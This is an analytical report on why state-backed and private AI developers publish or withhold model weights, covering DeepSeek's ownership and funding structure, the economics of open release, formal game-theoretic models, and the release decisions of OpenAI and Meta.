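# Why state-backed and private AI developers release or withhold their strongest models

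## What counts as a release, and what makes a developer state-backed?

An organization that trains an artificial intelligence (AI) model must decide who can use it and on what terms. Some developers post the model online for anyone to download. Others sell online access, limit access to a few chosen organizations, or keep the model for their own staff. In early 2025, the American company OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek announced models of comparable ability, but OpenAI kept control of its model while DeepSeek let anyone download its own (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025).

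State involvement may explain such differences. A government that owns, funds or directs a developer may want the developer's models spread as widely as possible, or it may want them withheld. Testing this explanation requires carefully defining "release" and "state-backed", which people use loosely.

### What the holder of the weights can do

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that combines them with the user's text to calculate a probability for each possible next piece of text. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until these predictions are good. Nearly all the expense goes into finding the right weights, and copying them costs almost nothing. Anyone who obtains the weights therefore has the model without having paid to develop it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, traces both the benefits and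 the risks of publishing the weights to this fact.

Someone who holds the weights can run the model on their own machines without the developer seeing or collecting anything. They can keep running it after the developer has moved on to something else. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data to change its behavior. This may make it better at reading medical records or strip out its refusals to help with dangerous requests. Özcan and colleagues note that removing safeguards this way takes little money or effort, and that users sometimes weaken them by accident while tuning for something else.

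A user with hosted access can send text to the provider's servers and read the responses. Some providers also sell fine-tuning, but the altered model stays on their servers and under their rules. Outside researchers can study how the model works only as far as the provider allows.

The difference between publishing a model's weights and offering it only as a hosted service is smaller in practice than it sounds. The strongest open-weight models need expensive servers, so most people who use them will do so through a company's hosted service. But that company need not be the developer. If the license allows it, anyone with enough computers can sell access to a published model at whatever price they like.

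Someone who has the weights still can't rebuild the model without the training data and code, which most "open" releases leave out. Özcan and colleagues therefore prefer "open-weight" to "open-source", which in software implies that anyone can see, change and redistribute the whole program.

### The range of release choices

Between total secrecy and total publication lie several distinct options, and they leave the developer with quite different powers.

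| Choice | What the developer can charge for | What it can monitor | What it can change | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing directly, though the model may improve other products | All use | Everything | Nothing is outside |
| Restricted release | Access, on negotiated terms | Who the users are and, on its own servers, what they do | The model and its safeguards, on its own servers | Access, one organization at a time |
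| Hosted access | Subscriptions or payment by volume | Prompts and answers, within its privacy terms | The model and its safeguards | Access, for one user or for all |
| Weights under a license with conditions | License fees where the conditions require them; hosting and support | Its own service, download counts and whatever users disclose | Future versions | Legal permission, if a user breaks the terms |
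| Weights under a permissive license | Hosting, support and custom work, against all comers | The same | Future versions | Nothing already published |
| Weights with data and code | The same, with less secrecy about methods | The same | Future versions | Nothing already published |

The big step is from hosted access to published weights, because it can't be undone. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a hosted model can add a filter the same day. Once the weights are published, it can release a safer version and hope that people switch.

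License conditions soften this less than one might expect. They might bar military use or require very large companies to negotiate separately, and a company with lawyers and a reputation will probably comply. But a developer can enforce a license only against those it can identify and sue. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users adapted models from the American company Meta even though Meta's terms forbade it. Conditions therefore protect revenue more than they prevent misuse, because a developer can identify most of the customers worth charging but few of the people likely to misuse its models.

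Restricted release covers a wider range of arrangements than the table suggests. The chosen organizations may use the model on the developer's servers, in which case the developer keeps almost all the control it has under hosted access. But if a government agency insists on running the model in its own data centre, the developer has to send it the weights and then rely on contract terms and the agency's security.

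The labels "open" and "closed" suit individual models better than whole companies, because one developer can publish a small model, sell access to a better one and keep the best for internal research, all in the same month. It can also publish last year's model once it no longer earns much. It is more useful to ask which model a developer released, how strong it was compared with the frontier at that date, and what the developer held back.

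### Distillation

Even when a developer withholds a model's weights, others can use the model's answers to copy some of its abilities. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the simplest version, someone sends the teacher many thousands of questions, saves the answers, and trains the student to give the same answers.

A richer version trains the student on the teacher's probabilities as well as its final words. If the teacher gives probability $p_i$ to each possible next piece of text and the student gives $q_i$, training reduces $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, which reaches zero when the two agree exactly. The student then learns more from each example, because the probabilities show which alternatives the teacher rated nearly as highly. Anyone with the weights can compute all these probabilities. Hosted services typically return text with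 at most a few of the probabilities, so an outsider usually has to use the simple version.

A student model learns only what the questions put to the original model happened to cover, and it may be too small to absorb everything the original can do. Still, a competitor can get part of the benefit of an expensive model for the price of querying it. A provider can forbid this in its terms and shut down accounts that send suspicious volumes of questions, but it can't recall answers it has already sold. Keeping a model internal prevents outsiders from distilling it. The developer can still distill it into a cheaper model and release that, so the internal model may still shape what the public gets.

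### Four ties between a state and a developer

"State-backed" covers at least four different relationships between a government and a developer. The government may own part of the developer, which can give it a claim on profits, a vote on decisions, or both. It may fund the developer through grants, investment, free computing time or purchases. It has legal power to order or forbid things, even at companies it has never invested in. Finally, officials may direct a company informally, through requests or hints about what they want.

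Informal state direction is the hardest kind to study because it leaves few documents and because a company that obeys a quiet request looks much like one that wanted to do the same thing anyway.

DeepSeek shows that these ties need not occur together. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the hedge fund High-Flyer, founded the company in 2023. DeepSeek first took outside capital in June 2026, in a round of about 51 billion yuan (some $7.4 billion). Until then, High-Flyer had paid for everything, according to Dina's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (2026). Liang was the largest investor, with around 20 billion yuan, as Jiang reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026). Observers had expected a state semiconductor fund to lead the round. The internet company Tencent supplied about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about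 5 billion. The state contributed 1 billion yuan, or 2% of the total, through the National AI Industry Investment Fund.

The second round closed in October at about 105.5 billion yuan. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* said the investors included "some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions". A Chinese account of that reporting, 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), puts the state investors' share at 27% of that round and about 19% of both rounds combined. The state investors included the telephone companies China Mobile and China Telecom, the insurer China Life, and the financial firms CICC and Citic Securities.

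Company records allow a rough check of the 27%. Nearly all the money went in through a partnership set up for the purpose, and 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, lists the partners with their percentages. The vehicles linked to those five institutions, plus one linked to the state-owned chipmaker SMIC, hold a total of 26.5% of the partnership. Adding the national AI fund, which invested separately, brings the state's share of the round to almost exactly 27%. The figure depends on which investors count as the state. Citic Securities and SMIC are listed companies that also have private shareholders, and some of the private funds on the list may be investing state money.

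State investors supplied 27% of the money in DeepSeek's funding round, but that bought them a little under 5% of the company. This stake is calculated from the post-round valuation of 615.5 billion yuan given in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026).

### Who votes at DeepSeek

Most of that stake carries no votes. In both rounds, investors had to put their money into limited partnerships, in which the limited partners supply capital and a general partner makes the decisions. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026) reports, based on registration records, that Liang owns 99% of the firm acting as general partner in both cases. China Mobile therefore has a claim on DeepSeek's future profits but no say at its shareholder meetings. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) states that the second-round investors in the partnership received no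 voting rights.

The national AI fund reportedly received different terms from DeepSeek's other investors. The trade journalist Read, in *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion*, cites a report in The Information that the fund invested directly in DeepSeek in the first round, kept its voting rights and was exempt from the five-year ban on selling that applied to the other investors.

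The records fit this. In July, 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) reported two new shareholders: the investors' partnership, with about 8.5%, and the fund, with about 0.28% in its own name. Paying 1 billion yuan for 0.28% implies a valuation of roughly 350 billion yuan, within the range the press reported at the time. Under Chinese company law, a direct shareholder votes in proportion to its capital unless the company's articles provide otherwise.

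That last condition has the weakest support. The published records list the shareholders, but not the articles of association or any side agreement. The Chinese reports that repeat the point about votes seem to rely on the same American story. The claim is probably right, but the evidence for it is one newsroom's sources and a shareholder list that matches them. "Alone" should also read "alone among the outside investors", since Liang votes too.

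The fund has too few votes to block Liang. After the second round, in which it bought directly again, the fund held 0.39%, according to 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026). Liang held 25.6% in his own name. Counting indirect holdings, IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) reports an estimate of 67.4% for Liang, and the two partnerships that his firm manages hold a further 24.3%. Chinese law requires two thirds of the votes to amend a company's articles, and Liang's estimated share is enough to do this alone.

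A tiny stake can matter if it comes with a contractual veto or board seat. None of the reports on DeepSeek mentions such a right, but the fund's better terms suggest it had some bargaining power, or that Liang saw an advantage in having it as a named shareholder.

DeepSeek seems to have had more bargaining power than the other investors. 杨 reports that DeepSeek vetted the proposed investors and turned at least one away, and that those who asked for better terms were mostly told the terms were not negotiable. Some state funds stayed out because their own rules did not allow them to invest through the partnership. This evidence comes from unnamed people close to the deal, but it is consistent with the structure on record. In ownership and funding, DeepSeek at the end of 2026 is a founder-controlled private company with a substantial minority of state money.

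Ownership does not measure the state's other two ties to DeepSeek, which are legal power and informal influence. Beijing had legal power over DeepSeek in 2025, when it owned no part of the company, and still has it. DeepSeek reportedly plans to list its shares in Shanghai, which would give the authorities another decision to make about the company. The new investors may also open informal channels. China Mobile and China Telecom sell cloud services to businesses and could become important distributors of DeepSeek's models, which would give them influence over the company with or without voting rights.

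Even a foreign government can affect a developer's choices without owning a share in it. According to 智东西, DeepSeek doubled the target for its second funding round partly because the price of a server with Nvidia's B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan during the four months of fundraising. The United States restricts the sale of these chips to China.

### Two other kinds of state tie

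The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi is a public research institute that the government owns and funds. CSET names it, alongside DeepSeek and France's Mistral AI, as a foreign source of capable open models. It has no founder who can outvote the state and no outside shareholders expecting a return. Publishing weights costs such an institute little revenue, since it may never have planned to earn much. But the government can still let the institute's scientists decide what to publish, so even full state ownership does not show that officials made a given release decision.

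By contrast, the government owns no part of an American company that has government contracts, and pays for a service as any customer does. It can apply export controls and other laws to the company, and it can tell the company what it wants. How much a contract matters depends on its size relative to the company's other revenue, and it may encourage secrecy. CSET suggests that military and intelligence agencies may find open models too unreliable for sensitive work and prefer to partner with developers of closed models, to have more control over how a model is trained.

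There is no reason to expect state ties to influence every developer's release decisions the same way. A government that wants prestige abroad may favor publication, while one that is buying a military advantage will not. The term "state-backed" covers both cases, so it helps to specify the kind of tie and its strength each time.

Timing can help separate the possible causes of a release decision. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in early 2025, more than a year before any state investor held a share, so state shareholding cannot explain that decision, though the state's legal power or informal direction still might. If DeepSeek becomes more secretive after 2026, the cause will be harder to identify. It could be the state investors, the private investors who put in far more money, the planned stock-market listing or the price of chips.

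The same difficulty affects any comparison across countries. Developers with strong state ties tend to differ from the leading American companies in how far they are from the frontier, how many paying customers they could lose by publishing, and how many chips they can buy. Each of these could affect release decisions with no official involved. If state-backed developers release differently, the cause could therefore be the state tie itself or these other differences.

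## What does a company gain or lose by publishing its model weights?

Some companies make money by publishing their weights and would publish them even if no government cared, while others would lose most of their income. Crediting a government with a release therefore requires some idea of what the developer would have done for commercial reasons alone.

### What publishing costs

The most obvious cost is lost income from hosted access. A developer that keeps the weights to itself can charge whatever customers will pay. Once it publishes them under a permissive license, competing hosts push the price down toward the cost of renting the chips. Taboga (2026) points to this limit on R1's price in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million output tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), while OpenAI charged $60 for its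 o1-preview. DeepSeek could hardly have raised its price to OpenAI's level later, since other hosts would have undercut it.

Publishing the weights rarely eliminates all of this income. Customers also pay for speed, a contract with a company they trust and software their staff already know, which a new host who downloads the weights can't offer straight away. Serving many users also takes a lot of hardware. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, it had to temporarily stop taking new subscribers because it couldn't serve them all. A developer short of hardware probably gives up less income by letting others host its model, since it would have turned some of those customers away.

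Publishing the weights also helps rivals. A competitor can study them, build its own product on them or distill the model into one of its own. This help matters more the further ahead the publisher is, because the leader can learn very little from a company well behind the frontier.

### What publishing can bring in

A company may make up the loss on something else it sells. Two products are complements when people use them together, so that a lower price for one raises demand for the other. The programmer Joel Spolsky used this idea on his blog, Joel on Software (2002), to explain why large companies paid programmers to work on free software. A company wants its product's complements to be as cheap as possible, and they get cheap when many sellers offer near-identical versions. The essay *Laws of Tech* repeats Spolsky's example of Microsoft. Competing manufacturers drove down the price of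 personal computers, so people bought more of them, which raised demand for Microsoft's operating system.

A company can gain from publishing its model weights when it earns its money elsewhere. Free models give people a reason to rent computers from a cloud company such as Alibaba or to buy chips from Nvidia. Outside developers' work on the models can also improve the products Meta uses to sell advertising. A company that sells only models has no other business to make up for any sales it loses by giving them away.

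Investors seemed to see it that way when Kimi K3 came out. Until then, the Chinese company Zhipu AI had the highest-scoring open-weight model on a widely used index. Between 15 and 17 July 2026, its shares fell 35.1%, and those of MiniMax, another Chinese company that depends mainly on its models for income, fell 17.1%. Among conglomerates with large AI laboratories, Alibaba fell 0.7%, Tencent fell 1.3% and Xiaomi rose 3.9%. Taboga warns against attributing these changes to the release, because company earnings and a flare-up of the war between the United States and Iran came on the same days. Shares in small AI companies also swing more than those of conglomerates in any week, though the gap between the two groups was very wide here.

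These figures also bear on another motive for publishing, which is to push down the price of a stronger rival's product. A publisher can gain from that if it buys the product itself, or if lower profits leave the rival with less to spend on its next model. Open models compete with closed ones to some extent. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that usage on one online marketplace shifts between them as their relative prices and abilities change. But around the release of Kimi K3, thinly traded contracts tied to the future share prices of OpenAI and Anthropic fell only 5.0% and 1.8%. A company that publishes to hurt the leader may mostly hurt developers whose models are closer to its own in ability.

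Publishing also lets outsiders improve the model. Habibi (2025) found in *Open Sourcing GPTs* that research activity among people working on language models rose after Meta released the weights of LLaMA. The publisher and everyone else can use what these outsiders learn without paying for it. Foster (2025) reports in *Openness in AI and downstream governance* that some critics accuse publishers of profiting from free labor.

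*Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) tries to estimate how much such later benefits matter, using data on 95 models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team between July 2023 and October 2025. It estimates that the immediate gains from being slightly more open covered less than half of the immediate cost. Jamison and Yu conclude that later benefits made up the rest, because outside developers' work improved the company's next model, which attracted more developers. A hundred extra outside developers was associated with an improvement of 0.05 in the next model's score, on a scale where the median model scored about 0.17. That would be a large effect, but the estimate is based on 62 pairs of successive models and is only weakly significant.

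The study also provides limited evidence about publishing weights, because every model in it already had public weights. The models differed in openness on matters like licenses, training data and documentation. Jamison and Yu assume that companies choose their openness to maximize profit over time. If a company published partly for prestige, or because officials encouraged it, this method would tend to count that motive as expected future profit.

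Publishing weights may also help a company recruit researchers and build its reputation. Researchers who want others to read and use their work may prefer an employer that publishes, and a good free model advertises its developers' skill. These benefits are plausible but hard to measure, and the formal models described below simply assume a value for them.

### An invented example

Suppose three companies each decide whether to publish their weights. In this invented example, publishing eliminates 80% of a company's profit from its model and adds 20 in profit from other sales.

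| Company | Model profit if closed | Lost by publishing | Gained in other sales | Net result | Net result with a public reward of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 100 | 80 | 20 | −60 | −45 |
| Middle | 40 | 32 | 20 | −12 | +3 |
| Trailing | 10 | 8 | 20 | +12 | +27 |

Without a reward, a company publishes if 80% of its model profit is less than 20, which means a model profit below 25. Only the trailing company's profit is that low. If a government gives 15 in cash, contracts or favors to any company that publishes, the threshold rises to 43.75 and the middle company publishes too. The trailing company also receives the reward, although it would have published without it. The leader stays closed because it would still lose 45 by publishing.

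The government has spent 30 and changed one decision. Someone checking the records later would find that two companies published their weights and received public money, and might well credit the government with both releases.

Real companies also differ in what else they sell, and a leader would publish too if doing so raised its other sales by more than 80. In Habibi's data on major models, for-profit organizations were less likely to publish than others, but the largest technology companies were about 20% more likely to publish than other for-profit developers. Under Habibi's theory, however, a company that owned nearly all the applications for language models would gain little from outsiders, because its own staff would already be doing most of the useful work. The companies most inclined to publish should therefore be those with a substantial but not overwhelming share of the applications.

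The 80% figure is also too simple. If someone else has already published a model that is nearly as good, customers have a cheap alternative, so the developer has little profit from its own model left to lose. Habibi found that for every 10 points by which a new model beat the best open one on a 100-point test, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to publish it. Worries about the safety of strong models could produce the same pattern, so profit may not be the whole explanation.

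A leading developer that keeps its best model closed may still publish a small model to help sell the closed one. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* predicts that the most successful open models will be small ones that complement closed agents (programs that carry out tasks in many steps).

The example also leaves out harm to outsiders, the subject of *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), and assumes that rivals don't react. The formal models that follow include rivals' reactions.

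### A developer, its customer and a newcomer

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2026) describes a hypothetical market with three businesses over two periods. In period 1 an incumbent developer has the only model. It sets a fee, either high ($w_H$) or low ($w_L$), and a degree of openness $\eta_1$ between zero and a maximum $\bar\eta$. Openness covers whatever makes the model easier to adapt, including weights, documentation, tools and license terms. A deployer, a company that builds an application on the model, then decides how much effort $Q_1$ to put into adapting it. More effort makes the application better, so people use it more. In period 2 an entrant offers a competing model at the low fee, and the deployer picks one of the two.

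Openness helps the incumbent in period 1, because an easily adapted model gets more use and every use earns the fee. It can hurt in period 2, because the deployer can reuse the public material to adapt the entrant's model. On the other hand, the deployer has by then gained practical experience with the incumbent's model, and that experience is no help with the entrant's. Let $k$ stand for how much each unit of use in period 1 lowers the later cost of adapting the incumbent's model. In period 2 both developers charge the low fee and open fully, since there is no later competition to fear, and the deployer stays with the incumbent if

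$$kQ_1 \ge \eta_1.$$

The left side is the value of experience with the incumbent's model, and the right side is how much the incumbent's earlier openness helps its competitor.

The incumbent earns its first-period fee times $Q_1$, plus $w_L Q_2$ in period 2 if it keeps the deployer. When experience matters little, the incumbent could keep the deployer only by restricting openness so much that it would lose more income in period 1 than it gained in period 2. It therefore opens fully, charges the high fee in period 1 and lets the deployer leave, a strategy Xu and colleagues call Harvest. When experience matters somewhat more, the incumbent restricts openness just enough to keep the deployer and still charges the high fee, which they call Defend. When experience matters a lot, the incumbent switches to the low fee so that the deployer will use the model heavily. The deployer then has so much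 to lose by leaving that the incumbent can be quite open again and still keep it, a strategy they call Dominate.

So as $k$ grows, openness first falls and then rises. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, maximum openness is 1.5, and their formulas imply that the incumbent chooses it for any $k$ up to 0.192. Openness then drops to about 0.32, rises gradually to 0.42, and jumps to about 1.14 when $k$ passes 0.237 and the incumbent lowers its fee. A very open company may therefore have given up on keeping its customers, or it may be fairly sure of keeping them.

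This result depends on the deployer's experience with one model not carrying over to another. If the deployer can reuse much of what it learned, the incumbent has a harder time keeping it as a customer, and Dominate can disappear. Xu and colleagues also assume that the two models are about equally capable, but in practice a deployer may switch simply because the new model is better.

The more awkward assumption for published weights is that the incumbent can open fully and still charge the high fee, because no one else in the model hosts its weights at a lower price. That is reasonable for documentation and tools, but for weights under a permissive license it conflicts with the price ceiling that Taboga describes, and Harvest would bring in considerably less than the model implies. The analysis seems more useful for deciding how much help to give customers than for deciding whether to publish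 the weights.

### Publishing in a race

*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) leaves out fees and customers. The players are teams, which may be companies or countries, and each wants the largest possible lead over its best competitor, or the smallest gap if it is behind. All teams choose at the same time whether to publish ($a_i = 1$) or withhold ($a_i = 0$).

Team $i$ would reach position $d_i$ through its own work. If it publishes, it gains $\delta_i$ from outsiders' contributions and from better recruits, while every other team $j$ gains $\Delta_{ij}$ from seeing its model. Its final position and its payoff are

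$$\mu_i = d_i + \delta_i a_i + \sum_{j \ne i} \Delta_{ji} a_j, \qquad u_i = \mu_i - \max_{j \ne i} \mu_j.$$

A team gains by publishing if $\delta_i$ is larger than the amount by which publishing raises the level of its best competitor, which may be a different team before and after. An outcome is a Nash equilibrium if no team could do better by changing only its own choice. A mix of publishers and withholders is therefore an equilibrium when no publisher would do better by withholding and no withholder would do better by publishing.

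Suppose three teams score 100, 70 and 40, and each cares only about how far it is ahead of or behind its best competitor. Publishing its weights would raise any team's own score by 5 points. The trailing team's weights would also add 2 points to the leader's score and 8 to the middle team's. If the trailing team publishes, it moves to 45 and the leader to 102, so the gap between them shrinks from 60 to 57. The middle team's gain doesn't matter to the trailing team, because the leader is still its best competitor. The leader's weights would add 15 points to each of the others, so publishing would cut its lead by 10. The middle team's weights would add 6 points to the leader, so publishing would leave it 1 point further behind. It is therefore an equilibrium for the trailing team to publish while the other two withhold.

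The model thus explains why trailing teams tend to publish, even if they are no more generous than the leaders. But it assumes the race is winner-takes-all. A company that depends on its customers, such as Zhipu, cares a lot about whether it ranks third, fourth or fifth. If finishing second is worth something, the neighbor's 8-point gain hurts the trailing team, which may then decide to keep its weights private.

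Mladenovic and colleagues also argue that it is NP-hard to decide whether a race has any equilibrium other than everyone withholding. No known method can settle this for every large race in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of teams. They translate 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, into a race, so a fast method for races would also be a fast method for 3-SAT. The races they construct are unusual because publishing can push some other teams backward. Their argument doesn't show that the problem is just as hard for races in which publishing only helps others.

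The result has little bearing on today's AI industry. Even with 12 serious competitors there would be only 4,096 combinations of publishing and withholding, and an ordinary computer could check them all almost instantly. But nobody knows the numbers to put in, such as how much OpenAI would gain from DeepSeek's weights, or what scale to measure that gain on.

Mladenovic and colleagues show that an equilibrium always exists if teams can publish partially. Their proof assumes that a half-open release brings half of each gain. That assumption may be reasonable for documentation, but weights are either public or not.

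### What a legal definition of "open" changes

Lawmakers can alter these payoffs too. The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some disclosure and documentation duties, so it can be worth money to count as open. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, represent such a rule by a threshold $\theta$ on a scale of openness from 0 to 1 and a penalty $p$ for any developer below it. A second company can then pay to adapt the model, and the two share the revenue. In the cases where the developer is choosing between closing and complying, it keeps the model closed and accepts the penalty if

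$$p < \theta\,[\alpha_0 + (\delta - \epsilon - c)\,\alpha_1].$$

Here $\alpha_0$ is the model's performance at release and $\alpha_1$ is its performance after the second company adapts it. $\delta$ is the developer's share of the revenue from a closed model, $\epsilon$ is its gain in reputation from an open one, and $c$ is the hosting cost it avoids by releasing the model openly.

The penalty therefore has to be larger to have any effect when the definition is stricter or the model is stronger. Developers of strong models may simply pay it and keep their weights closed. In the invented example with three companies, a charge of 15 for staying closed would lead the middle company to publish, just as a reward of 15 for publishing does, but the leader would pay the charge.

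A developer that does comply with a legal threshold for openness releases only what the threshold requires. If publishing the weights is enough to count as open, lawmakers should expect developers to release little else. This analysis assumes one developer dealing with one customer, so it leaves out the case where a rival has already published a similar model and the developer has less to lose by opening its own.

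### When a state is one of the players

None of these models includes a government that values its country's standing in the world. Mladenovic and colleagues allow a team to be a country, but its only goal is a technical lead. The steps below are inferences from the models, using invented numbers, not results their creators reported.

The simplest way to account for national standing is to give it a value $S$ and add that to the gains from publishing. A state that owned the three companies in the table would then publish a model whenever 80% of its profit came to less than $20 + S$. With $S = 15$, it would publish the middle and trailing companies' models, the same two that were published under the reward. It would publish the leader's model only if $S$ were above 60. Owning the leader wouldn't make this cheaper, because the treasury would lose in profit what it would otherwise have paid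 as a reward. A state that can order a company to publish without owning it gains the standing while the shareholders bear the loss. Without such an order, a government with modest aims would probably have a visible effect mainly on companies whose gains and losses from publishing were already nearly equal.

A further inference is that $S$ can be negative. If foreigners think better of a country because they can use its models, publishing adds to its standing. Nagle, a researcher interviewed by MIT Sloan, expects countries with little to spend to turn to open models, so there may be willing users. Özcan and colleagues note that the French company Mistral presents its open weights as a way for France to gain sovereignty in AI through international collaboration. But if a country's standing comes from having something nobody else has, it loses that standing by publishing. A government may also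 want weights for its own use. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that a government holding the weights controls the technology without depending on any vendor. However, a private copy would give it the same control, so this isn't necessarily a reason to want the weights published.

In the race model, whether a government wants a trailing team to publish depends on which country the leader belongs to. Suppose the teams at 70 and 40 belong to the same country, and its government cares only about the gap between its best team and the foreign leader. If the trailing team publishes, its compatriot rises from 70 to 78 and the leader from 100 to 102, so the gap narrows from 30 to 24. The trailing team gains only 3 points, but its government gains 6 and has good reason to encourage the release. If the trailing team is instead in the leader's country, the same release cuts that country's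 lead over its foreign rival from 30 to 24. The company still gains 3 by publishing, but its government would rather it didn't.

Public money can also work against openness. Xu and colleagues studied a small subsidy that a government pays for each use of a model. Depending on conditions, it moves the incumbent either from Defend to Harvest, which makes the model more open, or from Dominate to Defend, which makes it less open. In the second case, the subsidy increases use, and a higher fee earns more from that extra use, so the incumbent raises its fee by more than the subsidy and restricts openness. The deployer ends up paying more for a model that is harder to adapt. By this reasoning, a government that wants weights published would be safer paying for publication than for use.

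## Why do American companies keep their strongest models closed?

OpenAI and Anthropic make most of their money by selling access to their models. Meta and Google make most of theirs from advertising, and Nvidia sells mainly chips. If companies withhold weights to protect sales, OpenAI and Anthropic should keep their best models closed, Nvidia should publish its best model, and Meta and Google could do either. In practice, Nvidia is the only one of the five that publishes its best language model.

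| Company | Strongest model on general offer, late 2026 | How others reach it | Language models with published weights | Main source of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | Hosted access | GPT-2, gpt-oss | Subscriptions and API use |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | Hosted access, directly and through cloud partners | No Claude model | API use and subscriptions, largely from businesses |
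| Google | Gemini 4 | Hosted access | Gemma | Advertising |
| Meta | Muse Wonder Full | Hosted access for subscribers to its coding product | Llama, Muse Glimmer, Muse Spark Open | Advertising |
| Nvidia | Nemotron family | Published weights | Nemotron | Chips and other data-centre hardware |

### How OpenAI came to sell access

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (also called weights), but published only a much smaller version. It feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and two researchers from Brown University had already released a replica of the same size.

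OpenAI had nothing to sell, so lost sales can't explain this delay. Some critics suspected that it wanted publicity. OpenAI made the weights public at the end of the staged release.

OpenAI never published the weights of GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter successor to GPT-2, and instead began offering it through an API in June 2020. OpenAI said at the time that sales would pay for research, that the model was too big for most people to run, and that it could cut off anyone who abused it. All three reasons favored an API, so we can't tell from the decision which one mattered most. But in 2019, after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI had set up a company that could take outside investment, and Microsoft had put in $1 billion.

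### Why OpenAI published gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published two open-weight language models, its first since 2019, under the permissive Apache 2.0 license. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters and runs on a single Nvidia data-centre chip. The smaller has 21 billion and runs on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. *OpenAI Launches GPT-OSS, Its First 'Open' AI Models Since 2019* (Jackson, 2025) reports that the larger model performs about as well as o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI was then selling. Two days after releasing the open models, OpenAI launched a stronger model, GPT-5, and kept it closed.

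OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had explained the plan that spring in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. He said startups and developers wanted to fine-tune models for special tasks, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data. Chief executive Sam Altman told the press that OpenAI wanted to get AI "into the hands of the most people possible" (Fortune, 2025).

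Competition probably mattered too. In its account of the release, the software company Tessl recalls that Altman had conceded OpenAI might be "on the wrong side of history" about open source. He said this within two weeks of DeepSeek's release of R1. In *OpenAI publishes new open models*, the German technology site heise online also interpreted gpt-oss as a response to Chinese competitors.

The customers Lightcap described were the cheapest for OpenAI to give a model to. A bank that won't send its records to anyone else's servers was never going to buy hosted access, so OpenAI loses nothing when the bank downloads gpt-oss. But OpenAI may not have had to publish the model to serve these customers. Google announced in 2025 that it would let customers run Gemini in their own data centres, on hardware designed to protect the weights. That arrangement requires a contract and expensive equipment,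 which most startups would not bother with.

The larger model did threaten some sales, since people could now get roughly o4-mini's abilities for the price of renting a chip. OpenAI charged $4.40 per million output tokens for o4-mini. But the GPT-5 launch included GPT-5 mini, which was better than o4-mini and cost $2. Because OpenAI was about to undercut o4-mini anyway, publishing an equivalent cost it much less than the old price suggests. The order of the two launches therefore made commercial sense, though OpenAI may have had other reasons for it.

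Publishing the models also revealed little about how OpenAI trained them. OpenAI said it had used the same techniques as for its best closed reasoning models, but it withheld the training data and most of the details. In July, it had postponed the release to run more safety tests.

In October 2025, OpenAI followed gpt-oss with gpt-oss-safeguard, two models adapted from it that check text against a written policy. Nothing it has published since has come close to its flagships. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (October 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called a Meta model the strongest American open-weight model "by quite some margin". Excluding that model and one from the startup Reflection, he counted more than 20 Chinese open-weight models ahead of the best Western one.

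### Meta's case for publishing

Meta released the first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone leaked the weights within about a week. Later versions were free for most commercial uses. The largest version of Llama 3.1, published in July 2024, had 405 billion parameters and came close to the best closed models on many tests, closer than any model a leading American company had given away before.

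Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg defended the policy that month in the essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He appealed partly to the public good, writing that open source "is necessary for a positive AI future" (quoted in Fortune, 2025), but most of his argument was about business. Apple's control of the iPhone had limited what Meta could build, and he did not want Meta to depend on an AI supplier in the same way. If outside developers adopted Llama as a standard, their tools and improvements would make it cheaper and better for Meta as well. Publishing a model gave away little, because competitors would soon match it. Meta also didn't sell access to its models, as OpenAI did, so it had no such revenue to lose.

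These business reasons depended on Meta's situation in 2024, and several of them weakened over the next two years.

In April 2025, Meta published two Llama 4 models and previewed a third, Behemoth, with nearly 2 trillion parameters. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that Meta had delayed Behemoth because staff doubted it was enough of an improvement. By late July, Meta had paused testing and turned to a closed alternative, according to Gülen's *Meta may close future models over superintelligence risks* (2025).

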